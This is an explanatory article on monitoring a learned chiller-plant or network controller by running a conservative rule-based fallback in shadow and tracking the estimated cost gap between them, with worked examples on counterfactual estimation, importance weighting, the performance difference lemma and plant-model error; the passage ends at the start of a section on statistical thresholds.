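# Running a conservative fallback controller in parallel as a live safety signal

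## The two controllers, the shadow run and the gap between them

Running a fallback controller in parallel is a way to monitor an autonomous controller while it operates a physical or networked system. A controller reads sensors and issues commands, such as how hard a pump should work, when a traffic light should change, or how fast a computer should send data. Engineers increasingly use controllers that learn their behaviour from data, since these can run a system more cheaply than hand-written rules do. But a learned controller's decisions can get worse when the weather or the equipment no longer matches the data it learned from, and ordinary fault alarms don't go off because no component has failed. Operators can keep a simpler controller in reserve, ready to take over. In the parallel arrangement, this reserve controller receives the same live inputs and computes what it would do, without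 acting. Engineers estimate what the system would have cost to run under the reserve controller, subtract that from the cost under the active controller, and track the difference over time. A lasting rise is a sign that the autonomous controller no longer suits its conditions.

One example is a chiller plant, which supplies cold water for a large building's air conditioning using chillers (big refrigeration machines), pumps, and cooling towers that release the heat outdoors. Most such plants run on a rule-based program that turns machines on and off and sets their target values, or setpoints. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, put a learned controller in charge of two real plants and compared it with rule-based control. The learned controller used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions from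 the consequences of earlier ones, and chose new setpoints every five minutes.

Now take an invented plant of the same kind. The autonomous controller is the learned one, whose commands reach the machines, and under it the plant uses 90 kWh of electricity in an hour. The fallback controller is the rule-based program. It computes its own setpoints from the same readings and nothing passes them on to the plant, which makes this a shadow run. A plant model, meaning a simulation or learned predictor of how the machines respond to commands, converts those setpoints into an estimate of what the hour would have cost: 100 kWh. The gap is the cost under the autonomous controller minus the estimated cost under the fallback in the same outside conditions:

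$$\text{gap} = C_A - \hat{C}_F = 90 - 100 = -10 \text{ kWh per hour}$$

The hat marks an estimate. Outside conditions are the inputs neither controller chooses, here the weather and the building's cooling needs. At a gap of −10, the autonomous controller is worth having. A rise to −3 is already a warning, and above zero the fallback would do better. Luo and colleagues measured savings of 9% and 13% at their two sites, so a saving of about a tenth is realistic.

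### The trusted controller as the shadow

Shadow running usually goes the other way round. A company keeps a trusted controller in production and silently runs a new one beside it before release. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after tests on a calibrated simulation of the network and before a limited release to a small region or class of traffic. There is some evidence that the step is worthwhile. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of upgrades to software for embodied agents such as robots, compared shadow deployment with tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying of failed actions, because these cases appeared only under live timing. Shadow deployment caught 8 of them per run of the experiment. It also caught 17 cases of policy-related drift that the sandbox had missed. *Stepping Out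 of the Shadows* (2024) uses the same arrangement for training. A reinforcement-learning agent learns beside a conventional controller that already works reasonably well, to protect expensive equipment from the agent's mistakes.

Live monitoring with a fallback reverses the roles. The trusted controller is now the shadow, and the comparison continues for as long as the system runs. The drawback is that the estimate of 100 kWh rests partly on measurements of the fallback's energy use while it was in charge. Before a release, the trusted controller is in charge and supplies new measurements every day. Once the learned controller takes over, the last of these measurements get older each month.

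### Three differences that are easy to confuse

The difference in proposed actions is the easiest to obtain because it requires no plant model. For example, the learned controller might ask for condenser water, which carries heat to the cooling towers, at 22 °C while the rules ask for 25 °C. But this disagreement is weak evidence of which action is better. In some situations, the learned controller of Luo and colleagues made colder condenser water than the rules did. The towers used more power, but the chillers used less, and the plant used less energy overall. An alarm on disagreement would have gone off while the controller was saving energy. The better choice can also depend on the load. In Luo and colleagues' data, two chillers used more energy than one at about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW) but less than one at 800 tons.

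The difference in predicted cost puts a value on the disagreement. For a learned network controller in pre-release shadowing, Bista writes it as

$$\Delta_t = \hat{C}(s_t, a_t^{\text{learned}}) - \hat{C}(s_t, a_t^{\text{production}})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$, the two $a_t$ are the actions that the two controllers propose, and $\hat{C}$ is a calibrated predictor of cost. A positive value means that the learned action looks worse. The sign convention matches that of the gap, but both terms here are predictions, whereas the gap has a metered number as its first term.

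Suppose the plant model reads 5% low across the board. It predicts that the chiller plant will use 85.5 under the autonomous controller and 95 under the fallback. The difference is −9.5, close to the true −10, because the errors mostly cancel. Subtracting the fallback prediction from metered energy instead gives 90 − 95 = −5, which is only half the true saving. But if the autonomous controller's commands have started to work out badly in some way that the model does not capture, the difference between the two predictions will miss it, and only the meter will show it.

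Measuring the difference in cost requires each controller to have run the machines. Luo and colleagues alternated theirs daily for three months, discarded the two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. This is the nearest thing to ground truth, but it cannot run continuously because only one controller can drive the machines at a time, and each day under the fallback loses the autonomous controller's savings.

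Predicted differences do seem to be larger than measured ones in practice. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) averaged the results of earlier studies, weighted by their duration. Among studies that controlled whole buildings, average savings were 26% in comparisons with simulations and 15% in comparisons with measurements. The two averages cover different buildings and come with no formal statistical test, so their ratio can't be used as a correction factor. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024), on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, cites a survey of residential studies that shows the same tendency, though it may cover some of the same trials.

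A plant model with that bias makes the gap look too favorable to the autonomous controller. Suppose the fallback would need 94 kWh but the model estimates 100. If the autonomous controller uses 90 kWh, the true gap is −4 and the estimated gap is −10. The fallback becomes the better choice once the autonomous controller uses more than 94 kWh, but the estimated gap stays below zero until it reaches 100. A rise in the gap would still be visible, but the point where the estimate crosses zero doesn't reliably show when the fallback becomes better.

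Measured comparisons can also mislead. In trials covering a few zones of a big building, heat passes between those zones and their neighbours, and ignoring this can badly inflate the apparent savings, according to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026). *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* gives an average that fits this, with savings of 36% in studies that took measurements but controlled only individual rooms. Under either method, the result also depends on how good the fallback is. Any rival looks impressive against badly tuned rules, a point raised repeatedly at the workshop behind *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?*. At the sites of Luo and colleagues, the rules were tuned before the trial, so the 9% and 13% savings are relative to a decent baseline.

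### Why a difference is more informative than the energy bill

An operator could skip the fallback altogether and watch the autonomous controller's own cost. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) does something of this sort. It first runs a learned controller in a healthy environment to get one nominal value of reward, the score that the controller tries to maximise. During operation it keeps a moving average,

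$$\bar{R}_t = \rho R_t + (1-\rho)\bar{R}_{t-1}$$

in which $R_t$ is the latest reward and $\rho$ sets how quickly old values fade, and it phases in corrections as the average stays away from the nominal value. Where outside conditions barely change, this is simple and probably enough.

In a chiller plant during a heatwave, the autonomous controller's cost rises from 90 to 110, while the fallback's estimated cost rises from 100 to 120. The gap stays at −10 and gives no reason to blame the controller, though comparing its cost with a fixed baseline of 90 would suggest a failure. Some weeks later, the heat is gone and the building's pattern of use has changed. The autonomous controller handles the new conditions poorly and its cost is 104, while the fallback's estimated cost is back at 100. The gap is now +4, so the controller is doing worse than in the heatwave even though its cost is lower.

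Energy auditors face the same problem when they estimate what a renovation saved. The Efficiency Valuation Organization's *Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018) notes that nobody can measure savings directly, because savings are an absence of consumption. Auditors compare energy use before and after the renovation and adjust for changed conditions. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) describes a common way to make the adjustment. A function $\hat{E} = f(X)$ relates consumption to outside factors $X$, such as weather, over a baseline period. Auditors then apply the same function to the later period's weather to estimate what consumption would have been without the renovation. Metered consumption minus that estimate is the equivalent of the gap between the two controllers.

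That gap covers the whole building, however, so new tenants or a broken valve will change it just as a controller will. *Evaluating consumption effects of intelligent control algorithms for district heated buildings* (2026) argues that existing methods fail to isolate the effect of control because they track overall performance. Its method uses simulation to follow only the control-related difference over time, and is probably the closest equivalent in building research to the gap between the two controllers. The method needs "clean" calibration periods before and after the new controller is installed, with no other major change in either, and the paper validates it with an example from one real building. In computer networking, *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) similarly counts a learned controller as failing when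 it falls far short of a reference under identical conditions, not merely when its reward is low.

The heatwave example is oversimplified, because the normal gap also changes with weather and load. Luo and colleagues found that their controller saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high. They suggest this is because the machines then run close to full capacity, which leaves the controller fewer choices. A healthy gap might therefore shrink from −10 to −6 in a heatwave, so it makes sense to compare the gap with what is normal for that weather and load.

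With that allowance, we can read the autonomous controller's energy use and the gap together. Each cell shows the autonomous controller's energy use against the fallback estimate, in kWh per hour.

| | Gap steady | Gap rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Own cost steady** | No sign of trouble (90 against 100) | Conditions have become easier and the autonomous controller is not benefiting, or the fallback estimate has gone wrong (90 against 92) |
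| **Own cost rising** | Conditions are harder for both controllers, as in a heatwave (110 against 120) | The autonomous controller probably no longer fits, or the equipment has changed and the plant model has not (104 against 100) |

An operator who watches only the bill will miss the case in the top right cell. Some plants can switch off the compressors in cold weather and cool the water passively (free cooling). If the autonomous controller fails to make that switch, the bill looks normal and nobody complains, even though the fallback rules would have lowered it.

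### Which kinds of drift the gap can register

Drift is a lasting change in inputs, equipment, sensors or goals that makes a controller less suited to its task. It is routine in any system that runs for years. For networks alone, Bista lists changing traffic, new applications, firmware updates, shifting radio conditions and rule changes by operators.

The gap is best suited to detecting drift in the inputs, because a learned controller relies more on the patterns in its training data than fixed rules do. *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance* (2025) offers some support. It prepared a conventional traffic-signal controller and a learned one on each of 20 traffic scenarios, then ran every controller in all 20, for 400 evaluations per type. A measure of distance between traffic patterns predicted the loss of performance, particularly well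 for the learned controllers. This shows that unfamiliar inputs hurt learned controllers predictably. But the gap rises only if they lose more performance than the fallback does, which this result doesn't establish.

Equipment drift is harder. Over months and years, scale and dirt build up on a chiller's heat exchangers and its efficiency falls, then jumps back after a cleaning, as Luo and colleagues describe. Both controllers would have to work with the same dirty chiller, so the true gap may hardly change, but the estimated gap can change a lot. Say the fouling adds 8 kWh an hour under either controller. The autonomous controller's energy use rises from 90 to 98 kWh an hour, while a plant model calibrated on clean machines still estimates 100 for the fallback. The estimated gap therefore rises from −10 to −2, although an up-to-date model would estimate 108 for the fallback and the gap would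 still be −10. The operator then gets a warning about the controller, even though the actual problem is that the plant needs cleaning.

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested learned controllers in simulation against a shifted sensor reading, a failed sensor and gradually growing noise. In principle, such faults show up in the gap when they mislead the autonomous controller but not the fallback, for instance because the fallback's rules use fewer sensors. When both controllers depend on the faulty sensor, the gap can stay flat while both go wrong. Repairing a sensor can also cause problems. Luo and colleagues' controller learned to compensate for some miscalibrated sensors, whose temperature readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. A controller that has learned to correct an old error may well do worse for a while once the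 error is gone.

The gap between the controllers reflects a change of goals only if the cost used to compare them includes the new goal. If the building's owner starts to care about peak demand, a gap in total kWh doesn't show how well either controller limits it. A tighter temperature limit causes a worse problem if it is added to the fallback's rules but not to the autonomous controller, which then looks more efficient because it has a looser limit to meet.

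### Cost is not a safety limit

The simplest way to cut energy use from 90 kWh to 80 is to cool less, but the gap would then improve to −20 while the building overheated. Designers of real systems therefore keep safety limits separate from energy use. Luo and colleagues set their controller to minimise energy subject to 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's earlier system for data-centre cooling, which continuously checks for violated constraints and automatically falls back to a neutral state when it finds one, with rules and heuristics as backup. Poor energy performance does not trigger that failover. Nor does it trigger the switch in the Simplex architecture, a long-standing design that gives command to a trusted controller when the system nears the edge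 of its safe region.

The two signals can disagree in either direction. A gap of +4 with every temperature within bounds means waste, which can justify an investigation or an orderly handover of command to the fallback. A gap of −10 is not evidence that the plant is within its limits.

Much of the published evidence covers only parts of this arrangement, and different kinds of study measure different things. Research on runtime switching deals with safety limits and the moment of handover. Simulation and emulation can measure the gap directly by running both controllers under identical conditions, though those conditions are artificial. Field trials that alternate two controllers measure differences in cost, averaged over weeks or months. Silent tests in road vehicles, where software computes driving decisions but does not carry them out, mostly measure differences in proposed actions.

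## What can be inferred about a fallback that is not in control

During a shadow run, the fallback controller reads data from a plant that the other controller is driving. At noon, the fallback might output a command for condenser water at 25 °C while the plant stays at 22 °C. Five minutes later, it computes its next command from readings that its own command would not have produced. After a month, the log contains thousands of fallback commands but doesn't show how the plant would have responded to any of them.

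*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) defines the counterfactual trajectory of a policy, or rule for choosing commands, as the sequence of states and commands it would have generated from the same initial state, under the costs and disturbances that actually occurred. Calculating the cost gap between the fallback and the autonomous controller requires the cost of the fallback's counterfactual trajectory, but the log contains only the commands that the fallback computed along the autonomous controller's trajectory.

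### Why hourly differences do not add up

On a warm afternoon in the invented chiller plant, the autonomous controller cools the building more than necessary during the first hour, while the outdoor air is still mild and the chillers run efficiently. It then relies on the stored cold for two hours. The fallback never pre-cools, but it runs the chillers less if the building is already cold. All figures are in kWh.

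| Hour | Autonomous controller, metered | Fallback, starting from the real building | Fallback, on its own trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 85 | 85 | 100 |
| 3 | 85 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 290 | 270 | 300 |

Comparing the two controllers hour by hour from the real building's state gives differences of +20, 0 and 0, which add up to +20 and make the autonomous controller look wasteful. The true difference is 290 − 300 = −10. The hourly comparison is wrong because it counts the pre-cooling against the autonomous controller, then evaluates the fallback in a building that has already been pre-cooled.

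The error can also make the autonomous controller look better than it is. Suppose the controller cools too little, using 80 kWh each hour and leaving 20 kWh worth of cooling undone. A fallback that tries to restore the temperature at once would use 100, then 120, then 140 kWh, because each hour it starts from a warmer building. The hourly differences are −20, −40 and −60 kWh, for a total of −120. If the fallback had been in control throughout, it would have used 300 kWh against the autonomous controller's 240, a difference of −60. The building also still needs 60 kWh of cooling to get back to where the fallback would have left it, so the autonomous controller has saved nothing. Any comparison over a period of time has to account for the state at the end.

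How much this matters depends on how long past commands keep affecting the system. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each switch, or 24 decisions. In a network whose queues empty within a fraction of a second, hourly or even one-second differences may be adequate.

### One-step predicted cost

The estimator that takes the least computation is Bista's shadow-risk score. With the fallback as the shadow, the score is the predicted cost of the active controller's proposed command minus the predicted cost of the fallback's. Averaging the score over a day smooths it.

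This assumes that the consequences of a command arrive within the period the predictor covers, which is not true in the pre-cooling example. It also assumes that the predictor is accurate for commands that are not carried out. Bista's sample code for shadow validation illustrates the difficulty. Each record pairs the shadow controller's proposed action with the network's measurements after the production controller's action. The record has no field for the shadow action's results because that action was never carried out.

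Calibration doesn't get around this. Bista proposes to fit the digital twin, a simulation matched to one particular network, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{twin}} = \sum_t \lVert W(m_t - \hat m_t)\rVert_2^2$$

where $m_t$ is a set of measurements, $\hat m_t$ is the twin's prediction of them, and $W$ gives more weight to the measurements that matter most for safety. Every $m_t$ comes from a network under the controller in charge. A small loss is therefore good news about the conditions which that controller creates, and it may mean little for the conditions the fallback would have created.

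A more mundane error is to score the wrong command. Many systems pass commands through a safety filter before acting on them. In one of Bista's examples, a learned controller divides 100 blocks of radio capacity among three kinds of traffic and proposes 15, 75 and 10. Delays for the most urgent traffic are over their limit, so the filter changes the split to 30, 60 and 10. Bista advises logging both versions and learning costs from the executed one. A fallback in shadow should therefore have its commands passed through the same filter before the monitor estimates their cost. Otherwise, the monitor may estimate the cost of a command that the plant would not have executed.

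### A simulated run of the fallback

A plant model can do better by letting the fallback live with its own decisions. The usual notation is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the command, $\xi_t$ the outside disturbance, and $f$ the plant's response. The simulation starts from the real state at, say, six in the morning. The fallback issues a command, the model computes the next state under the recorded weather, and the fallback decides again from that simulated state. The sum of the simulated costs is the estimate. *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (2026) gives the condition for this to work. A simulator that contains the transition and cost functions, and observes the disturbances that actually occurred, can evaluate any policy on the same fixed scenario.

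Sometimes the disturbances needn't even have their own sensors. Xu studies linear systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$$

with state $x_t$, command $u_t$, disturbance $w_t$, and known matrices $A$ and $B$. Once the next state is visible, $w_t = x_{t+1} - Ax_t - Bu_t$ gives the disturbance exactly, and any policy's counterfactual trajectory follows by arithmetic. The catch is the word "known". If the equipment has changed and $A$ and $B$ have not, the subtraction puts the model's error into $w_t$, and a fouled chiller enters the record as bad weather. The simulation then applies this bad weather to the fallback too, which is correct only if the fouling would have hurt the fallback by the same amount.

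Even an accurate model gives wrong answers if it treats recorded conditions as external when the controller in charge influenced them. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this for video streaming, where an algorithm in the player picks the quality of each chunk of video. Engineers commonly test a new algorithm by replaying download speeds recorded under an old one. But a connection takes time to discover how much capacity it has, so a player that requests smaller chunks may get lower speeds on the same line. The study used more than ten months of data from Puffer, a streaming system that assigns algorithms to sessions at random. A hand-built simulator that replayed recorded speeds predicted that a retuned algorithm would stall at 1.34 times the rate of an established one. In a real deployment, it stalled at 0.7 times the established algorithm's rate.

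So the simulator got the sign of the comparison wrong. The same thing could happen in a chiller plant. The controller doesn't affect the outdoor temperature, but it does affect the cooling load, which depends partly on how cold it has kept the building. If the controller pre-cooled the building before the afternoon, replaying that afternoon's load tests the fallback on a building with pre-cooling that the fallback would not have done.

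*CausalSim* addresses this by inferring the hidden condition, such as the capacity of the line, and replaying that. Its error in predicting stall rates stayed within 28%, against 49–68% for the hand-built simulator and 29–187% for ordinary supervised learning. But it needs data from a randomised trial to learn to separate the condition from the controller's influence, and Alomar and colleagues expect operators to run a fresh trial whenever the system has changed significantly. A plant with one controller permanently in charge has no such data. They also point out that real data generally can't confirm an individual simulated trajectory, because the true one is unknown, so they could check only distributions over many sessions. Similarly, the operator of a chiller plant might verify the fallback's average cost over a season, but not its cost on a particular day.

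### How often to restart the simulation

A long simulation drifts from reality because each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the one before. Suppose the error in the simulated fallback's energy use is 1 kWh in the first hour, 2 kWh in the second, and so on. The errors add up to 21 kWh after 6 hours and 300 kWh after 24. If the autonomous controller saves 240 kWh over that day, the error exceeds the saving. Four six-hour runs, each starting from the real state, would accumulate a total error of 84 kWh.

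*When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which uses learned models to train controllers, gives a theoretical reason to keep simulated runs short. Its bound on the error of full-length runs contains a factor that grows with the square of the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It therefore recommends branched rollouts, which start from a state the real system visited and continue for only $k$ steps. Silent tests of driving software also use such restarts.

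Restarting can make the comparison misleading, however, because each restart begins the fallback from the state that the autonomous controller created. In the pre-cooling example, restarting every hour gives a misleading gap of +20. Restarting after two hours gives a fallback estimate of 100 + 100 + 85 = 285 kWh, for a gap of +5. Only the uninterrupted three-hour run gives the true gap of −10. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same trade-off in training. Branched rollouts keep the error in total reward small when the two policies are close and the model is close to reality, but a policy trained on extremely short rollouts does not take the future into account. It is doubtful that the two policies are close here, since a conservative fallback may behave very differently from the controller it backs up.

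It seems sensible to choose an interval longer than the plant's memory but short enough that the accumulated model error stays well below the gap. For the chillers, the interval would have to be more than two hours. If no interval meets both requirements, the plant model is not accurate enough for this use.

A monitor can also correct for the jump at each restart. Xu's method follows one reference trajectory and sometimes changes to another, and it adds a recovery penalty at each change for steering the system onto the new reference. The monitor would similarly add the energy value of the difference between the simulated building and the real one. After the first hour, the real building holds cold that would save the fallback 30 kWh over the next two hours. Adding that to the 270 kWh from hourly restarts gives the correct total of 300 kWh. But calculating the 30 kWh requires knowing how the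 fallback would use the cold.

### Reweighting the log

Statisticians have a way to estimate the performance of one policy from another's records without any plant model. Suppose the controller in charge chose at random, running one chiller in a quarter of the hours and two in the rest. To estimate the cost of always running one, give each one-chiller hour a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, give the others zero, and take the average. The general weight is the importance ratio

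$$w(s,a) = \frac{\pi_F(a \mid s)}{\pi_A(a \mid s)}$$

in which $\pi_F(a \mid s)$ and $\pi_A(a \mid s)$ are the probabilities that the fallback and the autonomous controller choose command $a$ in state $s$.

For a sequence of decisions, the ratios multiply. In this example, three consecutive matching hours get a weight of 64 and twelve get almost 17 million, so a few chance runs of matches determine the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) describes a per-decision variant that weights each cost only by the ratios up to that point, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

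The method also requires ignorability and overlap, according to *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021). Ignorability means that the log includes everything that influenced both the choice of command and its result. Nobody can test whether this holds. It is probably less of a concern here than where people make the decisions, because the controller is software and its inputs are recorded, but manual overrides by operators would violate it. Overlap means that the controller in charge must have some chance of issuing the commands that the fallback would issue.

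The method fails for this use because the two controllers' commands lack the necessary overlap. Most industrial controllers are deterministic and always give the same command in the same state. If the autonomous controller sets 22 °C and the fallback would set 25 °C, that hour gets a weight of zero. If both would set 22 °C, the weight is one. The weighted data therefore include only the hours in which the controllers agree, and those hours don't help in choosing between them.

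*Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (Lee, Guntara and colleagues, 2024) partly solves this problem by replacing the exact match with a kernel, a function that gives partial weight to commands close to the one the target policy would issue. A wider kernel uses more of the data but introduces bias, which grows roughly with the square of the width $h$. A narrower kernel makes the estimate noisier. The noise scales as $1/(nh^d)$ for $n$ records and $d$ numbers in each command, so a controller with a dozen setpoints needs a very large log. The method did well in simulated control tasks, but it still assumes that the controller in charge acts partly at random, over a range that covers the target policy's commands. If the log only has records at 22 °C, it can't be used to evaluate a policy that would command 25 °C.

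Dropping the hours without overlap doesn't solve the problem either, because the gap would then cover only the hours when the two controllers nearly agree. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that such trimming typically changes the population to which the estimate applies. Adding a little randomness to the autonomous controller has a different problem. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) notes that the variance rises dramatically when the probability of a command is small but above zero. For example, a decision that had a 1% chance of being made gets a weight of 100.

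Giving the fallback control for whole days chosen at random would show how it performs, since a day is long enough for the effects of each switch to fade. Doing this one day in twenty would lose 240 kWh of savings on each of those days, or 12 kWh per day on average. Simple averaging would then be nearly sufficient, and the reweighting would change the estimate very little.

### A value function for the fallback

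A value function accounts for the future cost of the state that a command leaves behind, which both the hourly comparison and the restarted simulation omitted. Let $V_F(s)$ be the expected future cost from state $s$ with the fallback in control throughout. Let $Q_F(s,a)$, the action value, be the expected cost of issuing command $a$ now and leaving everything afterwards to the fallback. The difference $Q_F(s,a) - V_F(s)$ is the advantage of $a$, the extra expected cost of issuing $a$ once instead of the fallback's command.

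Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the performance difference lemma, which connects these one-off differences to the total. Written for costs, with the autonomous controller as $A$, it reads

$$J_A - J_F = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_A}\big[\,Q_F(s, a_A) - V_F(s)\,\big]$$

where $J_A$ and $J_F$ are the expected total costs under each controller, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later costs, $a_A$ is the autonomous controller's command, and $d_A$ is the distribution of states that the autonomous controller visits. The left side is the gap. The right side averages only over states that really occurred, so the fallback's own trajectory has disappeared from the formula.

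The proof takes the cost of each step on the autonomous controller's trajectory, adds the fallback's expected cost from the next state, and subtracts its expected cost from the current state. In the sum over the trajectory, nearly all the fallback terms cancel between neighbouring steps. This leaves the autonomous controller's total cost minus $V_F$ at the start, which is the expected cost if the fallback had been in control throughout.

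Applied to the pre-cooled afternoon, with no discounting and figures in kWh, the calculation looks like this:

| Hour | Metered cost | Fallback's future cost, before the hour | Fallback's future cost, after the hour | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 300 | 170 | 120 + 170 − 300 = −10 |
| 2 | 85 | 170 | 85 | 85 + 85 − 170 = 0 |
| 3 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 85 + 0 − 85 = 0 |

The sum is −10, which is the true gap, and the entire saving appears in the hour when the controller made the clever decision. The naive comparison had assigned that hour a loss of 20.

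Other versions of the lemma fit a live monitor more closely. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which also credits the idea to Howard (1960), states it for a fixed number of steps, as in the table. *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) has a version for long-run averages, which suits a plant that never stops and gives the gap directly in kWh per hour. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) keeps the sequence of disturbances fixed, so both controllers face the same weather, exactly as in the definition of the gap used here. But the action values then depend on future weather, so the monitor must either wait for it or rely on a forecast.

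### Where the fallback's values come from

The lemma is exact if $Q_F$ is known, but that is a demanding condition. A common way to learn $Q_F$ is fitted Q evaluation. For every logged step, the algorithm adds the measured cost to its current estimate of $Q_F$ at the next state with the fallback's command, then moves the estimate for the logged state and command towards that sum. It repeats this until the estimates settle. This method also has a form of the overlap problem. As Lee and colleagues explain, the algorithm fits its estimates to the logged commands but also uses them at commands that the log may not contain, where they can be inaccurate.

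Old records from when the fallback was in charge contain its commands, but only for the states it visited then. For example, if it never pre-cooled the building, the records don't show what it does in a pre-cooled one. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. Advantages can be small on average over the states one policy visits but large over the states another visits.

Many learned controllers already have a value function, which is a reasonable way to choose the next action but a poor way to estimate how well the conventional controller would perform over a month. Its scores are calculated as if the learned policy takes over again after the present step. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* uses a single learned function of this kind to decide, at each step, whether the learning agent or the conventional controller should act. It scores both proposed actions and chooses the one with the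 higher score. Kakade and Langford's analysis shows that such scores predict the effect of handing a small fraction of decisions to another policy, but that the result of a complete replacement could be much worse than the scores suggest.

The values in $Q_F$ also become outdated. They reflect the plant's response, the weather, the occupants' behaviour, the fallback's rules and the cost function at the time of learning, and drift can change any of these. If the building now empties at noon, stored cold that was worth 30 kWh may be worth 5. Learning the new values requires either putting the fallback back in control or having an up-to-date plant model, so the old values become unreliable at about the time the gap is supposed to become useful.

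Fouling adds 8 kWh an hour to either controller's energy use, so the autonomous controller's afternoon takes 314 kWh and the fallback's would take 324. The true gap is still −10, but a monitor with the old values calculates 314 − 300 = +14 and wrongly recommends the fallback. Errors in the mid-afternoon values are less harmful. If the monitor values the pre-cooled building at 180 instead of 170, the first hour's advantage changes from −10 to 0 and the second hour's from 0 to −10, but the total is unaffected. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general version of the lemma with an arbitrary function in place of the true action values. When a monitor combines metered energy use with learned values, its total can be no more accurate than its estimate of the energy the fallback would use from the starting state. The lemma can show in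 which hour a saving arose, but it adds no information about the fallback.

The monitor could instead leave out the meter and use the difference between two learned values, $Q_F(s,a_A) - Q_F(s,a_F)$, where $a_F$ is the fallback's command. Like any difference between two predictions, it would stay at −10 after the fouling, which is correct, but it would also stay at −10 if the damage had affected only the autonomous controller, when it should change.

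### When the plant model describes a cleaner plant

A simulated fallback gives the same false alarm if its plant model still describes clean machines: the fouling moves the estimated gap from −10 to −2 while the true one stays where it was. The standard remedy is to simulate both controllers in the same model and keep the model's error apart. Write $\hat C_A$ and $\hat C_F$ for the model's estimates of the two costs and $C_A$ for the metered cost. Then

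$$C_A - \hat C_F = (\hat C_A - \hat C_F) + (C_A - \hat C_A)$$

The first bracket is the modelled difference between the controllers. The second is the model's prediction error for the controller in charge, which the monitor can check every hour. The split leaves nothing out, and a rise in one bracket may not mean the same as a rise in the other. The five invented cases below are in kWh per hour and include the true gap, which could not be known in practice.

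| What has changed | Metered cost | Model, autonomous | Model, fallback | Modelled difference | Prediction error | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Fouling costs either controller 8 more | 98 | 90 | 100 | −10 | +8 | −10 |
| The building's pattern of use | 104 | 104 | 100 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Worn fans in the cooling towers | 102 | 90 | 100 | −10 | +12 | +1 |
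| A fault in a chiller that only the fallback would start | 90 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 0 | −25 |

When the heat exchanger fouls, the modelled difference stays the same and the prediction error rises, so the operator correctly has the exchanger cleaned. When the building's use changes in a way the model captures, the difference rises and the error stays at zero, so the operator is right to suspect the controller.

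The remedy fails when the tower fans are worn. The autonomous controller works the towers harder because it makes colder condenser water, so the wear adds 12 kWh an hour to its energy use. It would add only 1 kWh an hour under the fallback. The autonomous controller is now the worse choice, but the modelled difference between the two hasn't changed, and the prediction error looks like a somewhat larger case of fouling. The error shows that the plant no longer matches the model, but not which controller's energy use the wear increases more.

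The faulty chiller is worse because neither signal shows a problem. The model is wrong only about a machine that the autonomous controller never uses, so no measurement reveals the error. An operator who later switches to the fallback for some other reason would find that it needs 115 kWh an hour rather than 100.

Frequent recalibration only partly helps. If the model contains the physics of heat transfer, refitting it to the fouled plant should raise both estimates by about the right amount. A purely learned predictor has fresh data only near the autonomous controller's setpoints and may extrapolate badly to the fallback's. With the worn fans, careless refitting could even do harm, because a model that spreads the extra 12 kWh evenly would predict 102 and 112. The prediction error would then be zero, and the modelled gap of −10 would look healthy.

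Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the fallback's own prediction error, which means letting it run the plant for a while. On a fouled plant, it would use 108 kWh an hour where the model expected 100, the same error of 8 as the autonomous controller. With worn fans, it would use 101, an error of 1 compared with the autonomous controller's 12, which suggests that the problem mainly affects the controller that relies on the fans. The chiller fault would show up on the first day the fallback tried to start that chiller. Trials that alternate the two controllers daily collect the same information but keep the fallback in control for longer. Emulators avoid this by running both controllers in step under identical conditions, but they provide the same information only if the emulated plant has the same faults as the real one.

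## Statistical thresholds for a widening gap

Even with a good plant model, the estimated gap varies from hour to hour. Suppose the chiller plant's gap averages −10 kWh an hour in normal operation, with a standard deviation of 8. About one reading in ten will be positive even when nothing is wrong, so an operator who gave the fallback command at the first positive reading would usually do so within a day.

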